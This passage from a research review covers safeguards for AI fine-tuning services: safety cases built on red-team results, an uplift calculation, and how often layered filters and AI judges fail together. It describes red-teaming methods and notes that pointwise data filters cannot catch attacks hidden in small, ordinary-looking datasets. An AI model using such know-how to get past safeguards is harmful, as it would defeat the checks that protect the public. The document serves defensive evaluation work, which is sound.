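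- **Outside testers.** Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on tamper resistance often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers tested the best defences, the figure was only several hundred.

No published defence appears to have passed all six, if only because researchers have hardly tested any against the attack by Davies and colleagues.

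### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), six industries in the UK use them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that AI developers start by stating what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers the developers are considering. Developers should then describe the safeguards, gather evidence with help from third parties, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this justifies the original claim.

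Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, made such an argument for an AI assistant. A red team (people who try to get past the safeguards on the developer's behalf) tries to get the assistant to fulfil a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each member gets fulfilled and how long it takes. Bans would interrupt the test, so members keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned. For each of these bans, the developer adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team estimates. The developer then uses an "uplift model" to combine these times with experts' estimates of how long real attackers would persist, and to estimate the expected harm.

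In a hypothetical calculation for a fine-tuning service, the red team needs 80 hours to obtain a harmful tuned model and would have lost six accounts. If replacing each account takes 20 hours, the total is 200 hours. Experts estimate that 1,000 people a year would try and that 5% would persist for 200 hours, which gives 50 harmful models a year. If 1 in 500 of these led to a serious incident that would not otherwise have happened, the service would cause 0.1 incidents a year. The provider can compare this number with a limit it set in advance.

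In the rest of the safety case, the provider has to justify the inputs to this calculation by arguing that the red team is at least as capable as the attackers in the threat model, that the tested safeguards match those in use, and that the team tried the right kinds of dataset. The six tests above supply much of the evidence for these claims. A proof could replace some of the red team's results, as long as the provider shows that the proof's assumptions hold.

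The argument also has to stay true as attackers learn. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the red team keeps working after release, and the developer has to correct the system within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the limit. A fine-tuning provider could probably react faster, because it can switch off individual tuned models.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also describes an "inability" safety case, an argument that a model lacks the skills to cause severe harm. For a fine-tuning service, this argument would have to cover every model customers could create, because their training data can add knowledge the base model lacks.

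A safety case is only as reliable as its weakest estimate. Any estimate of how many people would persist for 200 hours is largely guesswork, and a tenfold error there changes the final result tenfold. Clymer and colleagues' example covers novices with less than $30,000, so it provides little evidence about well-funded groups. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warns that safety cases may leave out important threats.

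### Whether several imperfect layers are enough

Many AI developers combine several safeguards because they accept that no single one is reliable. Dung and Mai give the standard argument for doing so. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail in only one in ten billion cases. But if they always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate is still 10%.

Most real combinations lie somewhere in between. For two layers that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share that both miss as

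$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer misses 10% and ρ is 0.5, both miss 5.5% of attacks, compared with 1% if they were independent.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured such overlaps in safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 test actions that should have been blocked. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of fixed text rules missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, which is about what independence predicts.

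Safeguards of different kinds may therefore complement each other well, though nobody in Yang's study tried to evade them. Improving one layer may not improve the whole defence. In the same study, extra rules lowered the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that combinations of three judges had missed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed got less encouraging results when they tested seven safeguards against prompt attacks designed with knowledge of each one. The measurements did not show any pair of safeguards failing more independently than two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model. A single classifier provided most of the protection. It cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%, but let through 19% of attacks of a second kind. The full stack also refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted from tests of the separate layers.

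All pointwise checks in a fine-tuning service share a statistical limit, and combining them does not remove it. If a provider runs ten different filters on each training example, any combination of their outputs still depends only on that example, so it is itself a pointwise check.

A provider can overcome this limit by adding layers that use other information, such as the whole dataset, the tuned model's activations or the account's history. These layers could still share a weakness, because a small dataset of ordinary questions may leave little evidence for either a statistical test or a reviewer of the account. To find out whether they do, the provider would have to test the whole system against attackers who know every layer.

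Each extra layer also adds false alarms. Five layers that each flag a different 1% of honest jobs flag 5% in total, so a new layer is worth adding only if it catches enough attacks the others miss.
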